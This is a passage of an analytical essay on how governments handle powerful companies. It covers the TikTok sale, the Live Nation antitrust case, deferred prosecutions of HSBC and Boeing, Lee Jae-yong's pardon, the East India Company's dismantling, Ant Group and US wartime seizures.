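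Fortune (2026), however, notes that the arrangement largely follows Project Texas, ByteDance's earlier offer to store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials inspect its code. Congress passed the law because it found that offer inadequate. The main difference now is the ownership. The law also requires a qualifying sale to rule out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" with the old owner. A licence looks very much like cooperation, particularly if the venture needs ByteDance's updates. ByteDance also kept its US advertising and online shopping businesses.

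The law let the president decide whether a sale qualified, and Trump decided that this one did. ByteDance clearly gave up ownership, but whether it also gave up control depends on Oracle's ability to find a hidden change in an algorithm Oracle didn't design, and outsiders have no good way to check. The users' calls in 2024 achieved little. TikTok's popularity with voters probably helped it more, because it gave the president a reason to wait for a deal that China would accept.

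### Live Nation goes over the prosecutors' heads

Live Nation promotes concerts, controls many venues, and sells tickets through Ticketmaster. The Justice Department let the two companies merge in 2010 subject to conditions on their conduct, then extended those conditions in 2020 after it found that Live Nation had broken them. In May 2024 the department and a group of states sued to break up the company.

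After Trump returned to office, Live Nation sought help from people close to him. Bloomberg Law's *Secret Deal to Avoid Ticketmaster Breakup Spurs Frantic Week* (2026) describes an October 2025 meeting with Justice Department officials at which the company had the help of Kellyanne Conway, who had managed Trump's 2016 campaign, and Ric Grenell, a Live Nation board member whom Trump had put in charge of the Kennedy Center, a national arts venue in Washington. Live Nation then had Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that also represented Trump in two appeals, handle its settlement talks.

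Live Nation's chief executive, Michael Rapino, met Trump in the Oval Office on 27 February 2026, three days before the trial was due to start. Rebecca Ballhaus, a Wall Street Journal reporter who investigated the case, told Rogin and Schmitz of PBS that Trump had called the meeting to discuss bookings at the Kennedy Center. She said that Trump asked how the case was going, Rapino answered that the talks had failed, and Trump then called the Justice Department and told it to settle. The department called the Journal's account "in material respects categorically false".

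Some of this is on the court record. The Tunney Act, which Judge Greene applied to the AT&T settlement, also makes a company disclose most of its contacts with the government about a proposed settlement. *Court filing reveals President Trump spoke to Live Nation CEO* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that Live Nation's lawyers told the court in June that Trump and Rapino had spoken about the lawsuit in February, but not about "substantive terms". The lawyers also said that White House lawyers had taken part in some of the talks. In October the company amended that disclosure and confirmed that Trump had briefly appeared at a meeting, according to *Live Nation Amends Trump DOJ Settlement Disclosure* (King, 2026). So the contact is certain, but the order to settle rests on the Journal's reporting.

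Rapino signed the settlement on 5 March, in the first week of the trial, and the judge heard about it four days later. Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster. It would pay $280 million towards the states' claims, give up 13 exclusive agreements to book concerts at amphitheatres, cap some service fees at 15% and accept eight more years of conduct rules. The department argued in court that the deal would help artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. Live Nation told the Journal that a company unable to get a meeting with the antitrust staff has every right to go to their superiors.

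AT&T did much the same in 1953, when its lawyer spoke to the Attorney General at a conference. Only the Justice Department had sued AT&T, so the department's settlement ended the case.

### The states carry on

A senior Justice Department official expected at least ten states to join the Live Nation settlement, according to OPB's *Justice Department and Live Nation reach settlement over illegal monopoly case* (2026), but only six did, all with Republican attorneys general. Balls & Strikes' *Donald Trump Really Wanted Your Concert Tickets to Be More Expensive* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on the Journal's reporting, says Bondi pressed the states to settle and warned Republican officials that the deal was "personal" to Trump. Thirty-three states and the District of Columbia refused, including Texas, Florida and other states with Republican attorneys general.

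The trial resumed with the states leading the case. On 15 April the jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing at major concert venues, and that Live Nation had illegally monopolised large amphitheatres and required artists who wanted to play in them to use its promotion services. The jury put the average overcharge at $1.72 a ticket, which the law triples.

The states have not yet won a remedy. In May the New York Attorney General's Office (2026) filed the states' first proposal, which would make Live Nation sell Ticketmaster and enough amphitheatres to end its monopoly, limit its return to ticketing, and give an independent monitor immediate access to its records. As of late November, the judge had not ruled on the federal settlement or on Live Nation's requests to overturn the verdict (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*). A trial on the remedy could begin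 in February 2027, and appeals would probably delay any breakup into 2028.

Live Nation argues that courts hardly ever order breakups in such cases, and cites Judge Mehta's refusal to make Google sell Chrome, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says Ticketmaster breakup threat is already over*. But Ticketmaster was a separate company until 2010, so it should be easier to separate than a browser or an advertising exchange that Google built into its other products. Conduct rules also have a poor record with Live Nation. AEG (2026), a rival that would gain from a breakup, told the Justice Department that it had seen firsthand the limits of the 2010 and 2020 rules. The department's own 2020 finding supports that complaint.

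### Why several enforcers make a difference

Federal antitrust law lets states bring their own cases, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1990, in California's suit over a supermarket merger, that a state can ask for divestiture. A company sued by several governments therefore has to persuade all of them to settle. In the Live Nation case there were 40 (39 states and the District of Columbia). If each independently had a 90% chance of settling, the chance that all 40 would settle would be 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. Attorneys general are not fully independent, because they share parties and donors and respond to the same shifts in public opinion. But many Republican attorneys general resisted a Republican president in this case, so they were more independent than Live Nation must have hoped.

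States that refuse to settle must also be able to run the case. These states had a large head start because the Justice Department had worked on the case with them for almost two years before it left. New York also had a private law firm, Winston & Strawn, whose partner Jeffrey Kessler spoke for the states when the trial resumed. A few small states starting alone would have had much more trouble.

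States that keep fighting a company in court after the Justice Department has settled can still lose. Nine states and the District of Columbia rejected the department's 2001 settlement with Microsoft, and the judge gave them little more than it already contained. Another group of states sued in June 2019 to stop the merger of the phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint. They continued after the department approved the merger with conditions the next month, and lost in 2020.

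Having so many enforcers also has drawbacks. A company that settles with one government can still be sued by dozens of others, which makes it less willing to settle at all, and it may face conflicting demands. Most state attorneys general are elected, and some will sue a large company for the publicity. These drawbacks seem acceptable when a company has better access to the president than the prosecutors do. Congress decides which laws states can enforce. It let only the US Attorney General enforce the TikTok law, so no state could take over when Trump told her not to act.

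## Companies and executives treated as too important to punish

The states could continue their case against Live Nation because antitrust law lets them sue. But only the Justice Department can bring federal criminal charges, so if it decides that convicting a company would hurt too many innocent people, no other government can seek a conviction under the same law. The department appears to have decided this about HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, in 2012. South Korean governments have freed convicted business leaders for similar reasons. A company can benefit from this reasoning without threatening anyone, although it helps if someone influential warns officials about the damage that punishment could do.

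### What a conviction sets off

Managers often fear losing a licence, a bank charter or government contracts after a conviction more than they fear a fine. Lawyers call these losses collateral consequences because they come from other laws and agencies rather than from the sentence. They can harm employees who did nothing wrong, customers who rely on the product, and suppliers who can't easily replace a large buyer. Since 1999, the Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider such harm before they charge a company.

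Some collateral consequences of a conviction are automatic, but many depend on an official who can let the company keep its licence or contracts. In those cases, prosecutors can ask the official in advance what they intend to do, and a conviction need not close the business.

A deferred prosecution agreement avoids most collateral consequences because the company is not convicted if it keeps to the terms. The company usually admits what it did in a written statement, pays a penalty and promises to improve its compliance programme, the staff and procedures that should keep it within the law. The agreement often lasts three years. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, but prosecutors usually don't file a charge.

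| | Guilty plea | Deferred prosecution agreement | Non-prosecution agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge in court | Yes | Yes, dismissed later if the company complies | Usually none |
| Conviction | Yes | No | No |
| Judge's power over the terms | Can reject the deal | Very little | None |
| If the company breaks the terms | A judge can punish it for violating probation | Prosecutors can pursue the charge | Prosecutors can bring a charge |

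### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. Andersen staff had destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) recounts that the firm tried to negotiate a plea with the Justice Department, which charged it with one count of obstruction of justice when the talks broke down. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002.

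The judge fined Andersen $500,000, a small sum for a firm of its size. But a convicted firm could not audit public companies, so Andersen gave up its main business at the end of August. Before the scandal it had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, about 28,000 of them in the United States. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had only about 200 employees.

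The prosecution was not the only cause of Andersen's collapse. An auditor depends on its reputation for honesty, and some clients left because of Enron before prosecutors charged anyone. But the conviction ended any chance of recovery. Many Andersen employees found work at the firms that took over its clients, so the number of jobs lost at Andersen overstates how many people were out of work for long.

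Corporate defence lawyers told a simpler story, in which a criminal charge put Arthur Andersen out of business and thousands of innocent people lost their jobs. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability and the Rise of Deferred and Non Prosecution Agreements* describes how the lawyers repeated this story until prosecutors moved away from convicting companies. Deferred and non-prosecution agreements rose from a few a year in the early 2000s to more than thirty in 2007.

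### Do convictions destroy companies?

For ten years after Andersen's collapse, nobody systematically checked what happened to other convicted companies. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff then examined publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2012), and found that none had failed because of its conviction. A draft of his study covered 51 companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. Of these, 36 were still in business under the same name and on the same stock exchange. Another 11 had merged or accepted a takeover on favourable terms. The remaining four had failed for reasons unrelated to their convictions.

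This is good evidence that most large companies survive a conviction, but weaker evidence about the companies prosecutors worry about most, because prosecutors chose which companies to convict and may have spared those they thought would collapse. Andersen was a partnership, so it wasn't in the sample. The sample is also small. If a conviction destroyed one company in twenty, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no such failure among 51.

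Markoff thought prosecutors should reserve deferred prosecution agreements for cases where a conviction would threaten a company's core business, as it did Andersen's, and prosecute the rest. Under that test, a manufacturer that polluted a river would have little claim to leniency, while a bank that might lose its charter would have a much stronger one.

### HSBC and the warnings from London

HSBC is based in London but needs access to the American banking system to move dollars for its customers. In December 2012 it admitted it had broken US laws against money laundering and trading with countries under sanctions. Its American bank had given Mexico its lowest risk rating and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican business. Drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. HSBC had also processed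 about $660 million in prohibited payments, many after deleting the names of customers in countries such as Iran and Sudan, and some payment messages carried the note "do not mention our name in NY".

HSBC paid about $1.92 billion and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. One analyst put the payment at about five weeks of the bank's income. Prosecutors did not charge any of its executives or employees over this conduct.

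The House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) reconstructs the decision from internal Treasury emails. Republican staff wrote it about a Democratic administration, and the committee did not officially adopt it. The Justice Department also never gave them its own records, so they had to infer its reasons. But the emails show clearly what happened in the autumn of 2012:

1. On 4 September the Justice Department's money-laundering section told other agencies, including Britain's financial regulator, that it was considering a guilty plea. Another email shows that the section had recommended one to its superiors.
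2. On 10 September George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the head of the US Federal Reserve, with a copy to the Treasury Secretary. He warned that prosecuting such an important bank could spread financial trouble to others, particularly in Europe and Asia.
3. The next day, British regulators told the agencies that even a threat to HSBC's American charter could cause "a global financial disaster".
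4. On 7 November HSBC executives went to Washington to argue against a guilty plea. Attorney General Eric Holder joined the meeting, and the department offered them a deferred prosecution agreement instead.

After a guilty plea, the official in charge of national banks would have had to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the charter, so its loss was not automatic. His staff said only that they couldn't rule a hearing out. The American government therefore had some control over the outcome the British feared, and could have tried to settle the charter question before asking for a plea.

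Nobody seems to have given the Justice Department a reliable estimate of the danger. It asked the Treasury, which replied that it could not offer "any meaningful assessment". The British regulators knew HSBC well and may have been right, but they also had a British bank to protect. Such a warning can be effective even if the disaster is unlikely. An official who sees a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss faces an expected loss of $10 billion, and can hardly prove that a conviction would be worth that much. A conviction would also deter other banks, but that benefit is hard to measure because nobody can observe the crimes they decide not to commit.

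The offer HSBC received was supposedly "take-it-or-leave-it", with a week to accept. The bank negotiated for another month and obtained changes. Under the first draft, for example, an executive who failed on compliance would lose the whole year's bonus. The final version covered only senior executives and made losing the bonus a possibility instead of a certainty.

Having several enforcers led to tougher enforcement in the Live Nation case, but not in the federal case against HSBC. New York's banking regulator had settled with another British bank that August before the federal agencies did, so they rushed to settle with HSBC first. The Treasury's sanctions office accepted the Justice Department's figure of $375 million for the office's part of the case before it had all the facts. The office also depended on the bank for evidence, and HSBC's lawyers had given it very limited information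 about roughly 700 of some 1,100 transactions involving Burma.

In March 2013, Holder told the Senate that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a charge might harm the national or even the world economy. Two months later he said that people had misunderstood him and that "banks are not too big to jail", but his earlier statement fits the emails better.

Later cases suggest that convicting HSBC would have been manageable. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to American charges in 2014, and five more large banks did so in 2015. Regulators let them keep the licences they needed, and no financial crisis followed. HSBC's case might have gone differently, since the financial system was weaker in 2012, when the euro crisis was still frightening investors. But the later pleas showed that prosecutors and regulators could convict a large bank without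 closing it.

### Boeing's two agreements

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down, and the pilots didn't know enough about the changes. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy, alleging that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about the software. The department filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines.

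The victims' families had no say in the agreement, although federal law gives crime victims the right to confer with prosecutors. When a representative of some families contacted the department in February 2020, the department said that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. It later apologised and blamed an internal miscommunication, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Judge Reed O'Connor, who heard the case in Texas, found that the department had violated the families' rights but concluded that he had no power to change the agreement.

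On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. That May, the Justice Department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, partly because it gave Boeing a veto over the government's choice of an independent monitor. The department's case record, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, lists a trial order in March 2025.

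The case never went to trial. In May 2025 the Justice Department, now under the Trump administration, signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked Judge O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation, and safety and quality improvements. The company could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

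Some families supported the agreement and others objected. The objectors argued that the fine was too low and that paying compensation should not let Boeing avoid a conviction. They also complained that the department had made a binding promise to Boeing before asking the judge to dismiss the charge, which left him little to decide.

Judge O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, though he accepted much of what the objectors said. In *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), he pointed out that the government had once insisted on an independent monitor because Boeing could not reform itself, but now trusted Boeing to hire a consultant. The Justice Department said it might lose at trial and noted that a jury had acquitted a Boeing pilot. O'Connor called this risk "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive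 had signed a confession and the pilot had defended himself by blaming the company. But binding precedent required him to presume that prosecutors were acting in good faith. He could refuse to dismiss the charge only if they clearly had a motive other than the public interest, such as a bribe.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 31 families asked an appeals court to revive the case. The court refused on 31 March 2026. It found that prosecutors had adequately conferred with the families on a video call, and that it had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal served the public. It also declined to consider the 2021 agreement, which no longer bound anyone because Boeing had breached it. In 2023 the same court had rejected the families' challenge as premature. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, called this a "cruel judicial bait-and-switch" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit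 Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). The court refused to rehear the case on 22 May, and its decision became final in that court in June.

Boeing's importance may have influenced both agreements that spared it a conviction, though the evidence is much weaker than in HSBC's case. Boeing is one of only two companies that make most of the world's large airliners, and a conviction could have stopped it from winning military contracts unless officials made an exception. But the Justice Department didn't give Boeing's importance as a reason in 2025, and it had been ready to accept a guilty plea a year earlier. A new administration's preference for settling would also explain the second agreement.

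### The pardon of Lee Jae-yong

Governments can also treat a single executive as indispensable. Lee Jae-yong runs Samsung, South Korea's largest business group. Prosecutors accused him of bribing a confidante of President Park Geun-hye to win government support for a merger that strengthened his control of the group. A court convicted him in 2017, and another released him the next year. After a retrial, he returned to prison in January 2021 with a sentence of two and a half years for bribery and embezzlement.

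Samsung's Lee Jae-yong left prison on parole in August 2021 after serving a total of 18 months. Business leaders and politicians had called for his release because of a global computer chip shortage and Samsung's role in a Covid-19 vaccine deal. The justice minister cited the "national economic situation and the global economic environment", according to DW's *Samsung's Lee Jae-yong to be released early on parole* (2021).

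In August 2022 President Yoon Suk-yeol, who had investigated the same scandal as a prosecutor, pardoned Lee. Lee's sentence had already ended, but the pardon lifted a five-year restriction on his employment (The Vibes, *Samsung boss gets presidential pardon from S. Korea*, 2022). The justice ministry said that the economy had lost vitality and that it feared a long slump (DW, *Samsung boss receives presidential pardon*, 2022). Lee promised to focus on investing and creating jobs (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Samsung Vice Chairman facing key tests following pardon*, 2022).

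The decision was popular. Hallo News reported a survey in which 77% of respondents favoured a pardon. It also cited a commentator who said some people thought Lee could hardly have resisted pressure from Park's government. But People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a civic group, said Yoon's government wanted a country "only for the rich".

Samsung's factories were vital to South Korea, but the government had much less evidence that Lee was. Critics told PBS that he had stayed in control of Samsung from prison. Either he had, and hardly needed his freedom to lead it, or the company had managed without him. The best argument for the pardon is that hired managers may hesitate to approve a very large investment or takeover without the head of the controlling family. But in May 2022, three months before the pardon, Samsung announced plans to invest 450 trillion won, roughly $360 billion,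 over five years.

Lee was later tried on separate fraud charges over the merger. The courts acquitted him, and South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in July 2025.

### Leniency and repeat offending

There are good reasons to be lenient. The people who committed the crime may have left the company, and a conviction mostly hurts shareholders and staff who had no part in it. Andersen's collapse also left large companies with four major audit firms instead of five, so its surviving competitors gained from its punishment. An agreement with the company can get victims compensation without years of appeals, and prosecutors can still charge the managers responsible. Punishing a bank harshly could also cause a financial crisis, which can't be undone, whereas a government that is too lenient can be stricter next time.

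That last argument depends on governments being stricter next time. In 2015 the Justice Department decided that UBS, a Swiss bank, had broken a 2012 non-prosecution agreement, and made it plead guilty to the original offence. But when Boeing broke a deferred prosecution agreement, it ended up with a non-prosecution agreement. South Korea's record is worse. Lee's father, Lee Kun-hee, received a pardon for bribery in 1997 and another in 2009 after a conviction for tax evasion. Chey Tae-won, the head of the SK group, received a pardon for accounting fraud in 2008, went to prison for embezzlement in 2013 and received a second pardon in 2015.

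Repeat offending is a problem in the United States too. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. Markoff thinks deferred prosecution agreements "have spectacularly failed" to prevent companies from reoffending. The figures don't prove this, because a company with 200,000 employees has more chances to break the law than a small one, and investigators watch it more closely. A later agreement also sometimes covers conduct from before the first one, as HSBC's 2018 deferred prosecution agreement did for currency trading in 2010 and 2011.

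Researchers would have to compare these companies with similar ones that were convicted to show that leniency causes reoffending. Convicted companies can reoffend too. A jury convicted Pacific Gas and Electric, California's largest utility, of six felonies in 2016 after a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people. The company caused the 2018 Camp Fire while on probation and pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. It kept its business throughout because millions of Californians had no other electricity supplier. When the probation ended in 2022, the judge who had supervised it for five years called the company "a continuing menace to California".

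## How governments overcame powerful companies

Besides convicting Pacific Gas and Electric, California could take it over. In 2020 the state passed a law that would let a new public corporation buy and run the utility if regulators decided it should lose its licence. California has not used that law, but other governments have taken over or dismantled companies that once looked too strong for them. Britain took 85 years to strip the East India Company of its power in India. China stopped Ant Group's share sale ten days after its founder criticised the regulators, and he lost control of the company a little over two years later. American presidents sent officials and sometimes soldiers into private businesses, until the Supreme Court restricted the practice in 1952.

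### A company with an army and friends in Parliament

The English Crown chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. After its troops won battles at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two other provinces. The company, whose stockholders elected its directors, now had the income of a state.

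*Government of India*, a legal history by Courtenay Ilbert, puts the company's army at about 30,000 men in the early 1770s. By 1803 it had roughly 200,000, twice as many as the British Army, according to historian William Dalrymple's New York Times essay of August 2026, reprinted in DT Next as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. *A Licence to Print Money* (Dublin Review of Books, 2019) gives 250,000 for the early nineteenth century.

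This army was of little use against Parliament because it was months away by sea, most of its soldiers were Indian, and its British officers were subjects of the king. The company's influence in London came from money. Dalrymple reports that about 40% of members of Parliament owned its stock and that more than a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament at some point. From 1767 the company also owed the government £400,000 a year in return for keeping its Indian revenues, so ministers who weakened the company risked losing government revenue.

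Parliament had set this payment because it believed the company was very rich, but the company was spending its revenue on wars while its employees made fortunes from bribes and private trade. A famine in Bengal in 1770 killed perhaps a fifth of the population by Dalrymple's estimate, and more than a third by Ilbert's. The directors kept paying dividends of 12% or more. In July 1772 they admitted that they were £1.29 million short of what they needed for the next three months, and in August they asked the prime minister, Lord North, for a loan.

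North's government lent the company £1.4 million in 1773 and used the occasion to restrict it. The two laws passed by what Ilbert calls "enormous majorities", even though many members of Parliament owned company stock. Those members may have voted for the laws because the loan saved their investment.

The government also let the company ship its unsold tea directly to America, and colonists threw some of it into Boston harbour. The rescue worsened the quarrel with Britain, but the colonists had already been resisting British taxes for years, so Dalrymple's claim that this law "cost Britain 13 colonies" is too simple.

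### How Parliament took control in six steps

| Year | What Parliament took | What the company still had |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | The choice of the first governor-general and his council | Its trade, army and territory |
| 1784 | The final say over government, war and taxes in India | Its trade and the right to fill most posts |
| 1813 | The monopoly of trade with India | The monopolies of tea and of trade with China |
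| 1833 | All of its remaining trade | The administration of India, in trust for the Crown |
| 1858 | Its territory, army, navy and staff | A legal existence and a dividend |
| 1874 | Its legal existence | Nothing |

In the 1773 Regulating Act, Parliament acknowledged that the East India Company's charters had lacked "sufficient force and efficacy" to prevent abuses, according to the text in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *India*. The act required the company's directors to send ministers copies of the letters they received from India about revenue, war and government, but gave ministers little power to change the replies. Three of the four members of the council serving with the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, outvoted him for years. The House of Commons called for his recall in 1782, but the company's stockholders kept him in office against their own directors' wishes.

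In 1783, Charles James Fox, a leading minister, tried to replace the East India Company's directors with seven commissioners named by Parliament. The Commons passed his bill, but King George III had it defeated in the House of Lords and dismissed the government. Opponents mainly objected that the bill would let Fox's allies hand out all the company's jobs.

The next prime minister, William Pitt, avoided this objection in 1784 by leaving most appointments with the company. He set up a Board of Control, a committee of ministers and other royal appointees that could read all the company's papers and rewrite the directors' orders to India. If the directors delayed, the board could have its own orders sent. Stockholders could no longer overturn a decision the board had approved.

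In 1813 the East India Company argued that its political authority and its trade were inseparable, because it needed the profits from trade to govern India. Microsoft later made a similar argument, that its browser was inseparable from Windows, but the East India Company's argument failed for a different reason. According to Ilbert, the way the company kept its accounts made it impossible to tell whether its trade, apart from its taxes, made any profit. Parliament let it keep the tea monopoly, the source of most or all of its commercial profit, and required separate accounts for trade and government from then on.

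When Parliament ended the company's trade altogether in 1833, it compensated the stockholders generously, with a dividend of 10.5%, or £630,000 a year, out of Indian taxes. Parliament could buy them out later at £200 for every £100 of stock. The stockholders then had much less reason to fight for the company, because their income no longer depended on its business.

Another law in 1853 took away the company's control of appointments and opened its civil service to competitive examination. This also weakened the objection that had defeated Fox, because ministers who took over India could no longer give all the best jobs to their friends.

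In 1857 Indian soldiers and civilians rose against the East India Company, whose rule UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* calls "high-handed and oppressive". The army suppressed the rising with great brutality, and in August 1858 Parliament transferred India to the Crown. Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858* says the change was not difficult because earlier laws had already made the company "a shadow of its former self". An 1873 Act arranged to pay off the stockholders, and the company ceased to exist in 1874.

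Much of the delay came from the company's charters, which after 1793 ran for twenty years each. Parliament had to decide the company's future when a charter ran out, but seldom did much in between. The 1793 renewal came at a bad time for reform, because Britain had just gone to war with France and the company's finances looked tolerable. Parliament renewed its privileges with few changes. Ministers also had no staff of their own to govern India, and many politicians were more afraid of letting ministers fill the company's jobs than of letting the company keep filling them.

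### Dalrymple's argument that states can win

Dalrymple concludes that "States can master corporations" and that governments today still have the tools but lack "the political nerve to use them". He is right that neither a private army nor a large group of stockholders in Parliament saved the East India Company, but the case is less encouraging than his conclusion suggests.

Three of Parliament's main steps to control the East India Company followed disasters. It acted in 1773 after a famine and the company's near-bankruptcy, in 1784 after two damning inquiries and a lost war in America, and in 1858 after a rebellion in which, by Dalrymple's account, hundreds of thousands of people died. Parliament also passed laws in 1813 and 1833 without a disaster to prompt it. By 1813 Napoleon had closed European ports to British merchants, who demanded access to Asian ports just as the company's charter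 was running out. The fixed deadline and pressure from well-organised rivals were enough to end a monopoly, but nobody with comparable influence in London was demanding better treatment for Indians.

Parliament's control also did little to stop the conquests. In the 1784 Act, Parliament declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". But the company's army grew several times over in the next twenty years, and by 1856 the company or its allies ruled the whole subcontinent up to the Himalayas. Ministers could forbid the wars and recall the governors-general who fought them, but they often preferred to keep the territory.

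The Crown then took over the company's empire, and Britain ruled India until 1947. Dalrymple concedes that the economic exploitation of India "continued much as before". Indian taxpayers also paid the stockholders' dividend for about forty years, at a total of some £25 million. Britain had brought the company under control, but the people in its former territories still had no vote on who ruled them.

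Comparisons with modern companies also need care. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman also likens today's technology giants to the East India Company. He grants that they have less economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The East India Company's fate, however, depended on Parliament rather than on its own size and influence, because only Parliament could supply the charter it needed and, at one crucial moment, a loan.

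### Ant Group

The Chinese government took control of a powerful company much faster. Ant Group ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users, and arranged loans through it. Banks supplied most of the money, and Ant kept only about 2% of the loans on its own books. In the autumn of 2020, Ant was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong in what would have been the largest share sale up to then, valuing the company at over $310 billion. On 24 October, Jack Ma, who founded Ant and co-founded the online retailer Alibaba, complained in a speech that Chinese finance had a "pawnshop mentality" and that regulators were stifling innovation.

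On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant had about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans outstanding, so if the rule had covered all of them, the amount it funded itself would have risen from about 34 billion yuan to 510 billion. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale on the grounds that the company might no longer qualify to list.

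Ant's lending posed a real financial danger, because the company earned fees on loans whose losses would mostly fall on banks. But the timing suggests that politics also mattered. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to halt the sale, and that officials were uneasy about politically connected investors who stood to profit from it. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, since no court examined the decision.

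In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba $2.75 billion in a separate antitrust case, and Ant agreed to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ant moved its consumer lending into a newly licensed company, in which a firm owned by the city of Hangzhou later took a 10% stake. In January 2023 Ant's shareholders changed their voting arrangements, which cut Ma's share of the votes from over 50% to about 6%. That July regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan, just under $1 billion, for breaking rules on consumer protection, payments and money laundering, and Alipay kept working throughout.

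The same month, Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, three-quarters less than in 2020. Good regulation would have caused part of that loss, because investors in 2020 had assumed that Ant could keep arranging loans while risking very little of its own money. Other companies lost value too. Alibaba's shares fell by about 80% between October 2020 and October 2022, as the government also moved against ride-hailing, private tutoring and video games.

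It is hard to say how much investment China lost because of the crackdown, since Covid lockdowns, a property slump and tension with the United States drove investors away at the same time. The Financial Times reported in 2024, using figures from the research firm IT Juzi, that the number of start-ups founded in China fell from about 51,000 in 2018 to about 1,200 in 2023. Databases like this often miss young companies until they raise money, so the real fall was probably smaller. The government evidently thought it had some damage to repair. Xi shook Ma's hand at a televised meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025, and that spring China passed a law promising private companies fair treatment.

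A government that can act this quickly may also be slow to discover its own mistakes. Ma was partly defending his own profits, but many people shared some of his criticisms of Chinese banks, and few executives repeated them after seeing what happened to him.

### Seizing companies in the United States

American governments have also taken over companies, mostly in wartime and usually briefly. In 1918 the Post Office took control of the country's telephone and telegraph networks, including the Bell System's. It left the managers in place, raised the rates and gave the networks back a year later. During the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt seized dozens of businesses, usually to end a strike or because an employer had defied the National War Labor Board, which settled labour disputes.

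The best-known seizure was of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused the War Labor Board's order to extend a union contract, and in April 1944 Roosevelt sent officials to take over its Chicago offices. Avery would not leave, so two soldiers carried him out. The government withdrew after about two weeks, but Avery kept defying the board, and in December the Army took over the company's properties in seven cities.

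In January 1945 a federal judge ruled this second seizure illegal, finding that the wartime law covered factories and mines but not shops. An appeals court reversed that ruling by two votes to one. The Army returned the properties in October, before the Supreme Court could decide the case. Avery continued to run Montgomery Ward until 1955.

President Truman tried to seize most of the American steel industry on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. His Defense Secretary, Robert Lovett, warned that any halt in production would endanger the troops. Truman claimed that the president's general constitutional powers allowed the seizure without a statute, and one of his lawyers told the trial judge that only elections and impeachment limited those powers.

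The Supreme Court rejected Truman's claim by six votes to three on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had considered giving the president power to seize businesses in labour disputes in 1947 and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion later became the standard test of a president's authority:

1. It is strongest when Congress has authorised the action.
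2. It is uncertain when Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden the action.
3. It is weakest when the action goes against what Congress has decided, as Truman's did.

Truman returned the mills at once. The strike lasted 53 days and slowed arms production, but it did not do the damage in Korea that Lovett had predicted. Like the British regulators who warned about HSBC, the officials who predicted disaster had a strong interest in avoiding even minor harm.

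A president who wants to seize a company today therefore needs a law that allows it, and the existing laws are narrow. A 1948 law lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', but the Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The Communications Act lets the president take control of communications networks in wartime.

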